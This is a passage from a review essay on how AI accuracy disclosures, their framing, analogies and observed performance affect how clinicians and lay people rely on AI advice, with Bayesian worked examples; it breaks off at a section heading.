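This could mean that experts are better at recognising bad advice, or only that they change their minds less often. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*, wrong AI judgments affected experts less than trainees, but experts also gained less from the AI overall (8.6 percentage points, compared with 14.2 for trainees). Experts may have had less to gain because they made fewer mistakes without the AI. The German dermatologists described earlier seem more like people who rarely change their minds, since they kept most of their right answers but also rejected nearly all useful corrections.

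How much a change in the stated accuracy matters should also depend on the clinician's expertise, even among clinicians who use the figure sensibly. The radiologist described earlier, who is right on 95% of clear scans and 65% of murky ones, should defer to the AI only on the murky scans, whether its stated accuracy is 70% or 90%. A primary care doctor who is right on 75% of clear X-rays and 55% of murky ones should defer only on the murky ones if the figure is 70%, but on all of them if it is 90%.

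In practice, clinicians who doubt their own reading can wait for the radiologist's report, an option lay participants did not have. The doctors in Singapore who felt less confident with chest X-rays therefore did not simply follow the AI.

### Workload and stakes

A busy clinician has less time to think about what a percentage means for a patient. She might follow a "90% accurate" AI to save time, or she might never read the figure. No study described here varied workload and disclosure together. The interviews in Singapore suggest that the effect of workload depends on the job. One doctor valued the AI on days when radiologists' reports took two or three hours. Another saw more than 40 patients a day but ordered perhaps two chest X-rays, and found little benefit. AI does not necessarily save time. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues took about 4% longer with it.

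Higher stakes seem to make physicians more reluctant to rely on AI. In the trial by Kim and colleagues, physicians deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant trusted the tool less, and relied more on their own examination, than those deciding whether to refer a patient to a specialist. Both differences were at most about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance to earn a $120 bonus for accurate answers, but this did not significantly change how the AI affected their performance.

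Legal responsibility may matter more than a bonus. None of the Danish physicians mentioned liability in their comments, and Huang and colleagues point out that Denmark compensates injured patients without blaming individual doctors. Doctors in Singapore worried about being held responsible for a mistake but felt protected because a radiologist would still read every X-ray. One said it would be unfair to remove that check and leave all the responsibility with the family doctor. The same briefing on high sensitivity might therefore reassure doctors much less in a clinic where nobody reads the X-ray after them.

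## Percent correct, percent wrong and other wordings

A hospital that wants its clinicians to resist wrong advice could try changing how it words the AI's accuracy figure. "80% correct" and "20% wrong" describe the same performance, but people may respond to them differently. Describing a feature of something in positive or negative terms, which psychologists call "attribute framing", can change how people judge it. In a 1988 experiment by Levin and colleagues, people rated a medical treatment as more effective, and were more willing to recommend it, when they read that it had a "50% success rate" rather than a "50% failure rate". Framing also affects doctors, who are more likely to choose surgery when they read how many patients survive it than when they read how many die.

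Wording may also affect how large a difference between two systems seems. An improvement from 90% to 95% correct sounds modest, even though it halves the error rate from 10% to 5%.

To protect patients without leading clinicians to reject useful corrections, a warning such as "20% wrong" must prompt clinicians to check the AI's advice, and checking must show them which advice is wrong.

### Dark cells and light cells

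Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested the two wordings on 175 Spanish-speaking university students, who imagined they were doctors looking for a rare disease. The disease and the tissue samples were fictitious. Each sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the majority colour determined whether the patient had the disease. The hardest samples had a 60/40 split. Everyone practised with feedback first, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed the practice round twice.

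The students then classified 60 samples, each with an AI's recommendation displayed above it. Before starting, 64 of them read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read nothing about accuracy. For all three groups, the AI was wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark cells and right on the other 50, so its true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded to 20%. They kept those ten samples out of the first ten trials so that nobody would see the AI fail at the start. Finally, the students classified 25 samples without the AI.

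The table gives the share of samples that students misclassified:

| What students read | AI wrong (40% dark cells) | AI right (60% dark cells) | 40% dark cells, after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Nothing | 29% | 5% | 19% |

On the easier samples, where the AI was always right, every group made errors at most 1% of the time. Vicente and Matute found no differences between the groups on samples where the AI was right.

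The statistical evidence for the order of 13%, 20% and 29% is weaker than the figures suggest. Vicente and Matute split the ten samples with wrong advice into the first five and the last five. On the last five, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group (p = 0.022), but the "80% correct" group did not (p = 0.262). No groups differed significantly on the first five, or after the AI was turned off. In an analysis of all ten samples that also accounted for which colour meant disease, the effect of the information was not significant (p = 0.068).

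Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors protects people better than emphasising accuracy, and they suggest that developers highlight the error rate. That conclusion requires a difference between the two wordings, but there was no sign of one on the last five samples (p = 0.997). One wording did better than no information and the other did not, but that isn't enough to show that the two wordings differ.

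The experiment was also too small to show that the wordings are equivalent. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads gives a 95% confidence interval for the seven-point gap that runs from about 5 points in favour of "80% correct" to 19 points in favour of "20% wrong". Researchers would need about 310 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of seven points.

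### What the students thought the error rate was

At the end, students estimated what percentage of the AI's recommendations had been wrong. The uninformed group's average estimate of 22% was closest to the true 16.7%. The "20% wrong" group estimated 27% and the "80% correct" group 35%.

Oddly, the positive wording led to the highest estimate of errors. Some students may have confused the two percentages. If eight of the 52 had answered "80%" by mistake, and the rest had answered like the "20% wrong" group, the average would be about 35%, and the answers would be about as spread out as they actually were. If so, this is a small argument for stating the error rate when users need to watch for errors, because they would not have to work it out from the accuracy.

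By the end, the uninformed students could estimate the AI's error rate fairly well, yet they had accepted more of its wrong advice than either informed group. The disclosed figure therefore probably helped in some way other than teaching students an error rate they would otherwise have missed. The uninformed group made significantly more errors on the last five samples with wrong advice than on the first five, while the two informed groups stayed about level. Perhaps the uninformed students gradually stopped checking the AI's verdicts, and seeing a figure at the start kept the others checking. However, the students gave their estimates only after the whole task, so the uninformed group may have known less about the error rate while using the AI.

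### Why disclosure could work on this task

Students who saw the "20% wrong" message accepted wrong advice less often and did not do measurably worse when the AI was right. Hospitals want disclosure to have this effect, but it was unusually easy to achieve in this task because students could check any verdict by looking at the sample.

In earlier experiments with this kind of task, people working alone misclassified at most 6% of samples. The rule derived earlier implies that someone who is right 94% of the time should never replace her own answer with an 80% accurate AI's. She makes few mistakes for the AI to correct, so she has almost nothing to gain from it. Over the 60 samples, participants made about two errors each in the "20% wrong" group and between three and four in the uninformed group, while someone who copied the AI every time would have made ten.

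The experiment therefore cannot tell whether students became more sceptical of every verdict or better at recognising wrong ones. Either change would reduce errors when the AI was wrong and have little effect when it was right, because the students didn't need the AI in those cases. In terms of the two reliance ratios, the experiment tests RSR but has hardly any cases that could reveal a fall in RAIR.

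A radiologist has much more to lose by becoming sceptical of the AI. On an unclear scan, a second look may leave her just as unsure, and the AI may have found a cancer that she can't see. If being told that the AI is "20% wrong" leads her to trust her own reading over the AI's on such scans, she will reject its useful corrections along with its mistakes.

The AI's errors were also easier to learn than those of a real system, because they all occurred on one visible type of sample and the AI failed on that type every time. A student who caught one error could look out for the next. Even so, the uninformed students accepted wrong advice on more than a quarter of these samples. They had shown in practice that they could do the task, so people evidently do not always check advice when they are able to. A general warning that AI can err, without a figure, reduced participants' errors of this kind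 in one of the researchers' two follow-up experiments, but not in the other while the AI was on.

### Letters, deserts and driving

Earlier research does not establish which wording is better. Lacson and colleagues reported in 2005 that people used an automated aid differently when they read that it was 80% correct than when they read that it was 20% incorrect. Participants searched for a signal letter among other letters, again a task in which people can check the aid's answer themselves.

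Kim and Song (2023), by contrast, found that stating an AI's accuracy and stating its error rate had much the same effect. In their experiment, 120 people chose items that would help them survive in a desert, with suggestions from an AI. Some read that it had 80% accuracy, some that it had a 20% error rate, and some read nothing about its performance. Vicente and Matute report that people who read either statement trusted the AI less and were less likely to accept its suggestions than those who read nothing about its performance.

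This is the opposite of what Lai and Tan found with hotel reviews, where people agreed with the AI more often after reading any accuracy figure, even 50%. The difference may come from what people expected of the AI. People who assume that an AI knows what to take into a desert may be disappointed to learn that it is wrong one time in five, while people who can only guess whether a review is fake may welcome any sign that the AI has been tested. Neither experiment measured participants' expectations beforehand, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the same figure could raise reliance on one diagnostic AI and lower it on another, depending on what clinicians already believed about each.

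Developers can also describe performance in words instead of percentages. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 30 people in a simulated self-driving car approaching a foggy junction. The car's system recommended either braking or going straight on, and the participant had seven seconds to decide. Before each of 16 drives, participants read a description of the system. A moderately reliable system was described as having either "a relatively high chance of driving task success" or a relatively low chance of failure.

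The wording made no significant difference to how much participants trusted the system or how often they followed it. How reliable the system really was made a large difference:

| Share of recommendations that were right | Share that participants followed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 76% |
| 50% | 52% |

The two columns match almost exactly, and participants made the right choice on 98% of drives. They could see whether a pedestrian was there, so they followed the good recommendations and rejected the bad ones, and a description of the system could do little to change their choices. With ten people at each level of reliability, Li and colleagues could have missed a modest effect of wording. Participants also saw both versions repeatedly, which may have made it obvious that the two meant the same thing.

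None of these experiments tested clinicians. Doctors respond differently to survival and mortality rates, so it is plausible that "10% wrong" would worry a radiologist more than "90% correct" would, but greater worry would not necessarily lead her to catch more of the AI's errors.

### Explaining the number

Perhaps people respond weakly to accuracy figures because they don't understand what a percentage means for their decisions. If so, explaining the figure might change their response more than rewording it would.

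Research on medical risks gave some reason to expect this, since analogies can help people understand numbers. One experiment found that comparisons such as "as a car alarm is to theft" improved answers to medical problems. They helped people with high numeracy (skill and ease with numbers) on the difficult problems and people with low numeracy on the easy ones. In another experiment, participants with low numeracy could tell risk levels apart only after reading how many cigarettes a day would be equally dangerous.

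Analogies can also change how serious risks seem without helping people distinguish between them. Barilli and colleagues compared risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 900 with the odds of drawing a red ball from a jar. The comparison lowered the perceived risk on a seven-point scale from 3.5 to 2.5 for the larger risk and from 3.1 to 2.1 for the smaller one, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) applied the idea to an AI's accuracy. The researchers asked 281 online participants to approve or reject ten loan applications, using details such as the applicant's income and credit history. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, so the researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

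One group saw only the AI's recommendation. A second also read that the AI was 75% accurate. A third read the same figure with one of three comparisons: the AI was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, as the AstraZeneca vaccine at protecting against Covid, or as French trains at running on time. The AI was right on seven of the ten applications.

| What participants saw | Participants | Correct final decisions |
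|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 87 | 54% |
| Recommendation and "75%" | 92 | 55% |
| Recommendation, "75%" and an analogy | 102 | 48% |

The figure alone did not significantly change reliance or accuracy. The agreement fraction, switch fraction, RAIR and RSR did not differ significantly across the three groups. Only the accuracy of the final decisions did (p = 0.003), and it was lowest in the group given the most help with the figure.

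Participants who knew the subject of their analogy well found it more useful and felt they understood the AI better, but they didn't rely on the AI more appropriately. Of the 57 people who disliked their analogy, 14 said that the percentage had been clear enough by itself. One participant complained of never having taken a French train, and another thought weather forecasts were usually wrong.

Numeracy made no significant difference either. Participants who rated themselves as good with numbers got 50% of their final decisions right, and those who rated themselves as poor got 55% right. If misunderstanding the percentage were the main obstacle, the more numerate participants should have done better. The comparison is a weak test of that idea, though, because it includes people who never saw a percentage, and participants rated their own numeracy instead of taking a test.

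He and colleagues suggest that the analogies made participants more aware that the AI could be wrong, so that relying on it seemed riskier than trusting themselves. This could explain the lower accuracy, but it should also have reduced agreement with the AI, which did not fall significantly. Participants' ratings of their trust in the AI didn't change either. The drop in accuracy amounts to less than one extra mistake per person, so any conclusions drawn from it should be tentative.

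In a second study, the researchers gave 248 new participants all three analogies in turn, with four applications for each. People were far less familiar with French trains than with forecasts or the vaccine, but they relied on the AI about equally with all three analogies. This makes it less likely that the first study failed because of badly chosen analogies. The second study can't show whether analogies are better or worse than the figure alone, because every participant received an analogy each time.

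### Do users overrate themselves?

Participants in the first study had good reason to follow the AI more often than they did. In a pilot with 20 people, participants deciding alone were right on only 43% of the applications, below the 50% expected by chance. The researchers had deliberately included difficult cases, and on those the pilot participants were right 20% of the time. If someone who is right 43% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the AI will be right in about 76% of the disagreements, but the study's participants switched to its answer in only about 40% of them.

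He and colleagues think participants probably overrated their own skill, a possibility raised earlier for face matching. If participants thought they were better than the AI, an analogy that made its 75% accuracy more vivid would change nothing, or would only remind them of the 25% it got wrong. The researchers link this overestimation to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it.

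They did not ask participants to estimate their own accuracy, so the explanation remains untested here. The hotel-review experiment did not support it, since people there were more likely to underestimate their scores than overestimate them. Loan decisions may differ, because common sense seems enough to judge an applicant's income and credit history.

Participants may also have learned little from the figure if they already expected something close to the 70% that people guessed for the AI fact-checker described earlier. He and colleagues note that Yin and colleagues also found that stated accuracy increased reliance only when it was 90% or 95%, not 60% or 70%. People learn more from an unusually high figure, which is also more likely to exceed their estimate of their own accuracy.

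Correcting participants' view of their own skill would probably have helped them more than explaining the AI's accuracy. If they had followed the AI on every application, they would have been right 70% of the time instead of 52%, though they would also have accepted all three of its wrong recommendations.

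## When stated accuracy meets observed accuracy

A clinician may read an AI's stated accuracy once and then use the AI for years. Suppose a radiologist reads that her AI is 90% accurate, but it is right on 16 of her first 20 scans. She must then decide how much weight to give the stated 90% and the observed 80%. Much of the later research on this question builds on three experiments with lay people by Yin and colleagues.

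### Predicting second dates

In the first experiment, 1,994 American online workers read about the two people on each of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one wanted to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. Some participants read that the AI had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large data set, and were reminded of this figure with every prediction. Others read nothing about its accuracy. After 20 dates, participants saw their own score and the AI's, which was 80% for everyone. Nobody learned which individual predictions were right.

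The stated figures were the actual accuracies of four AI systems the researchers had built, measured on a test set of 500 people. All four systems made the same predictions for the 40 dates.

The table gives the share of the variation between participants that stated accuracy accounts for, a measure of effect size known as η²:

| | Before the feedback | After the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 3.6% | 0.7% |
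| Switch fraction | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

All six effects are statistically significant, but those after the feedback are much smaller. Before the feedback, people who had read that the AI was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than the other groups did. Afterwards, no two groups differed significantly in agreement fraction, and the few differences in switch fraction were mostly between the 60% group and the two groups given the highest figures. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no significant difference at either stage.

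The AI made the same predictions in every group, so people who followed it more after reading a higher accuracy figure were not getting better advice. Four of its first 20 predictions were wrong. Yin and colleagues do not report how often people followed right and wrong predictions separately, but an example shows the likely tradeoff. Suppose a participant is right on 60% of the dates by herself, and her errors are independent of the AI's. Over 20 dates, the AI's predictions differ from about 6.4 of her wrong answers and 2.4 of her right ones. If a higher accuracy figure makes her switch in 50% of these disagreements instead of 30%, she gains about 1.3 correct answers and loses about 0.5. Her RAIR rises from 30% to 50%, but her RSR falls from 70% to 50%.

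In the second experiment, 757 participants read that the AI was 60% or 90% accurate, then learned halfway through that its observed accuracy was 55% or 100%. When the observed accuracy was 100%, people who had read 90% still followed the AI significantly more than people who had read 60%. When it was 55%, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.5 for both agreement and switching).

In the third experiment, 1,042 participants saw the AI score 55%, 80% or 100% on the first 20 dates. Everyone then saw the same predictions for the last 20 dates, including four wrong ones, so the later advice was no better for people who had seen a higher score. They still followed it more, whether they had read at the start that the AI was 50% or 90% accurate.

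The stated figure also still had an effect in this experiment, even after an observed score of 55%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the effect reappeared because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%. If so, a poor observed score weakens the influence of the stated figure but does not always remove it. Rechkemmer and Yin later studied both kinds of accuracy together with confidence scores.

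### Comparing the AI with oneself

In the first experiment, participants in every group agreed with the AI more after the feedback than before it, including those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then learned that it had scored only 80%. If they had judged the AI by whether it matched its stated accuracy, they should have followed it less.

Yin and colleagues think that people compared the AI's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the AI, so the feedback showed most people that the AI was better at the task than they were.

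Participants might also have compared their own score with the AI's stated accuracy. To check this, the researchers looked at 176 people whose scores fell between the AI's stated and observed accuracy, such as someone who was told the AI was 60% accurate, scored 70%, and then learned that the AI had scored 80%. If that person compared their score with the stated figure, they would trust the AI less after the feedback. Instead, the switch fraction among the 176 rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the group, but the rise was significant only in the two larger groups.

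One group in the second experiment was an exception. These people had read that the AI was 90% accurate, then learned that it had scored 55%, and had scored even lower themselves. They did not follow the AI significantly more afterwards, perhaps because it had fallen so far short of its stated accuracy. The whole analysis was exploratory. Because everyone saw the feedback screen, fatigue or growing familiarity with the AI could also explain some of the general rise in reliance.

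It is sensible for people to compare the AI's accuracy with their own, because the rule derived earlier also depends on which is higher. Yin and colleagues suggest that people should try a task alone before using an AI, to find out how good they are at it. This could help people who overrate themselves, as the participants judging loan applications may have done.

### How much experience should change a belief

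Bayes' rule provides a benchmark for combining the two figures. One common version treats the stated accuracy as if the user had already seen the AI handle a certain number of cases, *S*:

believed accuracy = (*S* × stated accuracy + number right) / (*S* + number seen)

The table applies this to two people who have read different figures and then see the AI get 16 of 20 cases right:

| Weight of the stated figure (*S*) | Belief after reading 60% | Belief after reading 90% | Gap |
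|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 73% | 83% | 10 points |
| 20 cases | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| 500 cases | 61% | 90% | 29 points |

If the stated accuracy comes from a test on 500 cases very similar to the clinician's own, 20 new cases should hardly change the clinician's estimate of the AI's accuracy. The stated figure deserves less weight if the test took place at a different hospital, where the AI may have performed better or worse.

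The effect sizes from the first experiment give a rough estimate of how much weight people gave the stated accuracy. η² depends on the square of the differences between groups, so its fall from 6.1% to 1.4% means the differences shrank to a little under half their original size. In the formula, the gap between two people shrinks to *S*/(*S* + 20) of its original size, which matches the observed fall when *S* is about 18, or about 15 if the calculation uses the agreement fraction. If people follow an AI in proportion to how accurate they think it is, participants treated the stated accuracy as if it came from fewer than 20 cases, although they had read that it came from a large data set.

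The formula also implies that people who have read that the AI is 90% accurate should think less of it after seeing it score 80%, yet such people followed it more. A drop in their confidence in themselves can explain this. Suppose a participant initially believes she is right 85% of the time, gives this belief a weight of 20 cases, and then learns that she got 12 of 20 right. Her estimate of her own accuracy falls to 72.5%, while her estimate of the AI's falls from 90% to 85%. The difference between the two estimates grows from 5 points to 12.5, so she has more reason to follow the AI even though she now thinks it is less accurate.

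A fixed weight cannot explain why the stated figure lost its effect after a score of 55% but kept it after 100%, because the formula leaves the same gap in both cases. People may give the figure less weight when their own experience contradicts it. A 90% accurate AI would score 55% or less on 20 cases only about once in 17,000 attempts, so someone who sees that score has good reason to think the stated figure is wrong or does not apply. But a 60% accurate AI would get all 20 right even more rarely, about once in 27,000 attempts, and the stated figure still had an effect after that score. People may be quicker to dismiss a stated figure that turns out too high than one that turns out too low. The difference may also have arisen by chance, since the third experiment did find an effect after 55%.

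*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked how people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy changed from case to case. The 240 participants used an AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. After each of 30 trials, they learned whether the AI had been right and reported how accurate they expected it to be. Their beliefs moved in the right direction, but at only about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes.

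*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the data behind this average and found that the reported belief did not change in 67% of trials. When it did change, it moved by nearly as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. People may have ignored most of the feedback, or their beliefs may have changed too little for them to bother moving the slider. Those who never changed their answer ended each task about 30 percentage points away from the AI's real accuracy on average, compared with 21 points for everyone else.

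Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next, although that accuracy differed between tasks. For every 10 points higher their belief was at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Clinicians using a hospital system that reads both chest X-rays and fractures might likewise judge its accuracy on fractures partly by how well it has read chest X-rays.

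### What 20 cases reveal

An AI that is 90% accurate will get 16 or fewer of 20 scans right about 13% of the time, so the radiologist who saw her AI get 16 right may feel misled by the 90% figure even if it is correct. An AI that is only 80% accurate will get 18 or more right about 21% of the time, and so appear to be at least 90% accurate. The 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 20 runs from 58% to 92%.

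If the clinician initially thought the AI was equally likely to be 80% or 90% accurate, she should now put the chance that it is 80% accurate at about 71%. She would need about 85 cases with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that an AI sold as 90% accurate is really 80% accurate.

People form opinions of an AI after only a few cases. Yin and colleagues warn that a few early failures may lead users to distrust an accurate AI, and they want designers to explain how uncertain a score from a few cases is. An AI that is 90% accurate has a 41% chance of making at least one error in its first five cases, so if ten radiologists start using identical copies on different patients, about four will see an error within those five cases.

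The timing of an AI's errors can affect how far people trust it, although under Bayes' rule only the totals of errors and correct outputs should matter. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) describes an experiment in which people reviewed the output of an image classifier that made its errors either early or late, with the same overall accuracy. Experts who saw errors early trusted it less throughout, while those who saw correct outputs first adjusted their trust as they went along. Novices relied on it too much because they did not know enough to notice its errors.

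### After a visible error

Pharmacists also lose more trust in an AI after an error than they gain after a correct output, a pattern called "negativity bias" in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 30 pharmacists checked whether 100 bottles contained the right pills, with help from an AI that was 82% accurate. After each bottle, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI.

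This asymmetry may be rational. Someone who believes that an AI is 90% accurate already expects it to be right, so she learns little from another success. If she holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen the AI get 18 of 20 cases right, a success raises her estimate to 90.5%, while an error lowers it to 85.7%. An error should therefore change her estimate nine times as much as a success, or 4.6 times as much if she started at 82%. The pharmacists rated their trust and did not estimate the AI's accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether they overreacted.

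Clinicians can still overreact to an AI's errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research with clinicians, describes studies in which trust fell sharply after errors even though the AI was performing as well as expected. A stated accuracy might help by preparing clinicians for some errors. A radiologist who knows that 90% accuracy means about two errors in 20 scans has less reason to abandon the AI after the first one.

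Some errors may damage trust more than they endanger patients. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* complained of AI that repeatedly mistakes nipple shadows or heart monitor leads for disease. They can easily recognise these false alarms, so they are unlikely to act on them. But if the mistakes make the AI seem generally unreliable, radiologists may also ignore it on unclear scans where it could help.

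People may also be more forgiving of an AI's error when they have just made the same one themselves. In Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, 50 pharmacists did a similar task with an AI that was about 79% accurate. In one version, the AI gave advice only when it disagreed with the pharmacist's decision. It sometimes misjudged a correctly filled bottle as containing the wrong pills. When it challenged a pharmacist who had rightly accepted such a bottle, trust fell by about 7 points more, on a 100-point scale, than when the pharmacist had also wrongly rejected the bottle.

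Seeing an AI's errors does not necessarily make people better at rejecting wrong advice. In the pilot study mentioned earlier, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 nurses and 9 physicians judged an AI's advice on 21 invented patients. They learned after each patient whether the advice was correct, and they earned points for accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. The AI was right about the first four patients and wrong about the next two. In one of the two sets of patients, average trust fell from 5.4 out of 7 for the fourth patient to 3.6 for the fifth.

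Participants gave this rating before they learned that the advice was wrong, so learning of the error cannot have caused the drop. They had probably noticed that the advice looked doubtful, but 28 of the 68 (41%) still accepted it. The AI gave wrong advice on ten more patients, and participants accepted it 51% of the time. The patients differed, so some of the later errors may have been harder to spot. But there is no sign that participants became better at rejecting wrong advice, even though the feedback eventually showed them that the AI was wrong more often than right.

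### When clinicians never learn the outcome

The pharmacists and nurses learned the right answer within seconds, but a radiologist may wait months or years for it, or never learn it. False alarms also far outnumber missed cancers in screening, as in the earlier example of a hospital checking its AI. That AI will raise about 1.5 false alarms per batch of 20 scans on average, but will miss a cancer in only about one batch in 25.

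False alarms are also easier to discover than missed cancers. The radiologist may recognise a false alarm immediately, or learn from further tests that the patient is healthy. If she and the AI both miss a cancer, another hospital may find it years later. Even with perfect follow-up, 500 scans would include only about five cancers, and an AI with 80% sensitivity has a 33% chance of catching all five. She could easily conclude that the AI raises too many alarms but never misses anything, and so check its negative results less carefully than she should.

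Whether a clinician finds out if the AI was right also depends on her decision. If she follows a positive result and orders a biopsy, she finds out, but if she overrules it and sends the patient home, she may never know. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, point out the same problem in college admissions, where nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have done.

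People can lose trust in an AI even when nobody tells them it was wrong. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities, such as fractures, on X-rays of arms and hands. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in this study. Each participant saw three of these examinations, with the AI's diagnosis and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it, but never learned the correct answers.

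Average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among the students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among the qualified radiographers. Sixteen of the 94 participants gave no final rating, which may have affected these averages. The participants still followed the AI to some extent, since their accuracy rose from 49% to 63% when it was right and fell from 62% to 58% when it was wrong. They had no outcomes to judge the AI by, so their loss of trust must have come from something else, such as the heatmaps or the AI's disagreement with their own reading.

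### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Lu and Yin tested whether people judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. They used the speed-dating task and began with 20 dates on which most people feel confident of their answer. The 301 participants each worked with one of three AIs, each right on 14 of the 20 dates. One AI gave the same answer as most people on 40% of these dates, another on 70% and the third on all of them. The third was therefore wrong on the same six dates that most people confidently got wrong.

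Everyone then judged ten harder dates, on which all three AIs made the same predictions. Participants relied more on an AI that had agreed with them more often, and thought it was more accurate. They followed it more whether it was right or wrong, so agreement increased both useful corrections and over-reliance.

This way of judging an AI can mislead a radiologist badly. The next table returns to the three situations described earlier, in which the AI is 90% accurate and she is 80% accurate, but their errors overlap to different degrees:

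| | Independent errors | Shared hard scans | AI errs only where she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's true accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Scans on which the AI agrees with her | 74% | 79% | 90% |
| Accuracy if she always picked the right side | 98% | 95.6% | 90% |

If she treats her own readings as correct, she will think the first AI is 74% accurate and the last one 90%. But the first could help her most, because each can catch many of the other's errors. The last one seems best only because it never errs on a scan she reads correctly.

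Agreement with an AI is a better guide to its accuracy when people are good at the task themselves. In Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, lay people decided whether tweets were offensive with help from an AI that was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. They trusted the more accurate versions more, presumably because they could tell when an answer was wrong.

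Clinicians seem naturally inclined to check whether an AI agrees with them. Radiologists interviewed in *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* wanted to test an AI personally on "thousands and thousands of mammograms" before trusting it. One would run it on scans she was sure were benign, "just to see if AI shares my opinion". Testing on thousands of mammograms could give her a reliable estimate of the AI's accuracy if she knew the outcomes. Without them, more mammograms would only give her a more precise estimate of how often the AI agreed with her.

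Correcting an AI can also distort a user's impression of its accuracy. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, had people check an AI that draws boxes around objects in images. Those who had to adjust the boxes thought the AI was less accurate than did those who only marked each answer as right or wrong. All groups thought it got worse over time, although its accuracy stayed the same. In two further experiments, people corrected the words an AI had used to identify the topic of a text. They thought this AI improved over time, though its accuracy had not changed either.

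The radiologists who complained about nipple shadows wanted a way to report such errors to the developer. Marking an output as wrong with a simple button may not lower their opinion of the AI much, but redrawing its marks on many scans could make it seem worse than it is.

A hospital could follow up its own patients and report how often the AI was right, which would give clinicians a better guide to its accuracy than how often it agrees with them. In another experiment by Lu and Yin, 466 people learned the AI's overall score, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 dates. Their reliance then depended on this score, and how often the AI had agreed with them no longer made a significant difference.

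Radiologists could not tell from a local score which outputs to doubt, because it is an aggregate figure. They might learn more from reviewing the cancers that the AI missed, as players of the assembly-line game did from seeing each error. The nurses received the same kind of feedback but did not visibly improve, perhaps because the errors they saw had no obvious feature in common.

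## Error rates and confidence scores for individual outputs

A hospital that finds one accuracy figure too coarse can report how often the AI's positive and negative results are wrong, how accurate the AI is for particular types of patient or image, or how likely each output is to be correct. More specific figures are more relevant to the scan a radiologist is reading, but each is based on fewer test cases.

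### Separate rates for positive and negative results

In the clinic used as the first example, the AI was 90% accurate, but 27% of its positive results were wrong (the false discovery rate, or FDR), as were 5% of its negative results (the false omission rate, or FOR). A radiologist who knows both rates can require different amounts of evidence to overrule a positive result and a negative one.

Of the 220 patients with a positive result, 160 had the disease and 60 did not, odds of about 2.7 to 1. Suppose a missed case and a false alarm do equal harm, and the AI's errors and hers are independent among both diseased and healthy patients. She should overrule a positive result only if what she sees on the scan is more than about 2.7 times as common in healthy patients as in diseased ones. Of the 780 patients with a negative result, 740 were healthy and 40 were not, so to overrule a negative result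 she needs findings more than 18.5 times as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones. If she knew only that the AI was 90% accurate, she would have no reason to treat the two results differently.

The harm each type of error causes matters as much as its rate. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the clinician needs evidence of 27 to 1 to overrule a positive but only about 1.9 to 1 to overrule a negative. The AI's negative results are still more reliable than its positive ones, but she should overrule them on much weaker evidence.

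The FDR and FOR would also save clinicians some arithmetic. The Danish physicians described earlier saw only sensitivity and specificity, and gave the AI's negative results about half the weight they should have. No experiment appears to have tested how clinicians use the FDR and FOR when shown them, although researchers have shown both rates to people acting as jurors. Both rates depend on prevalence, as the screening example showed, and the same FDR still applies to every positive result.

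### Accuracy by type of case

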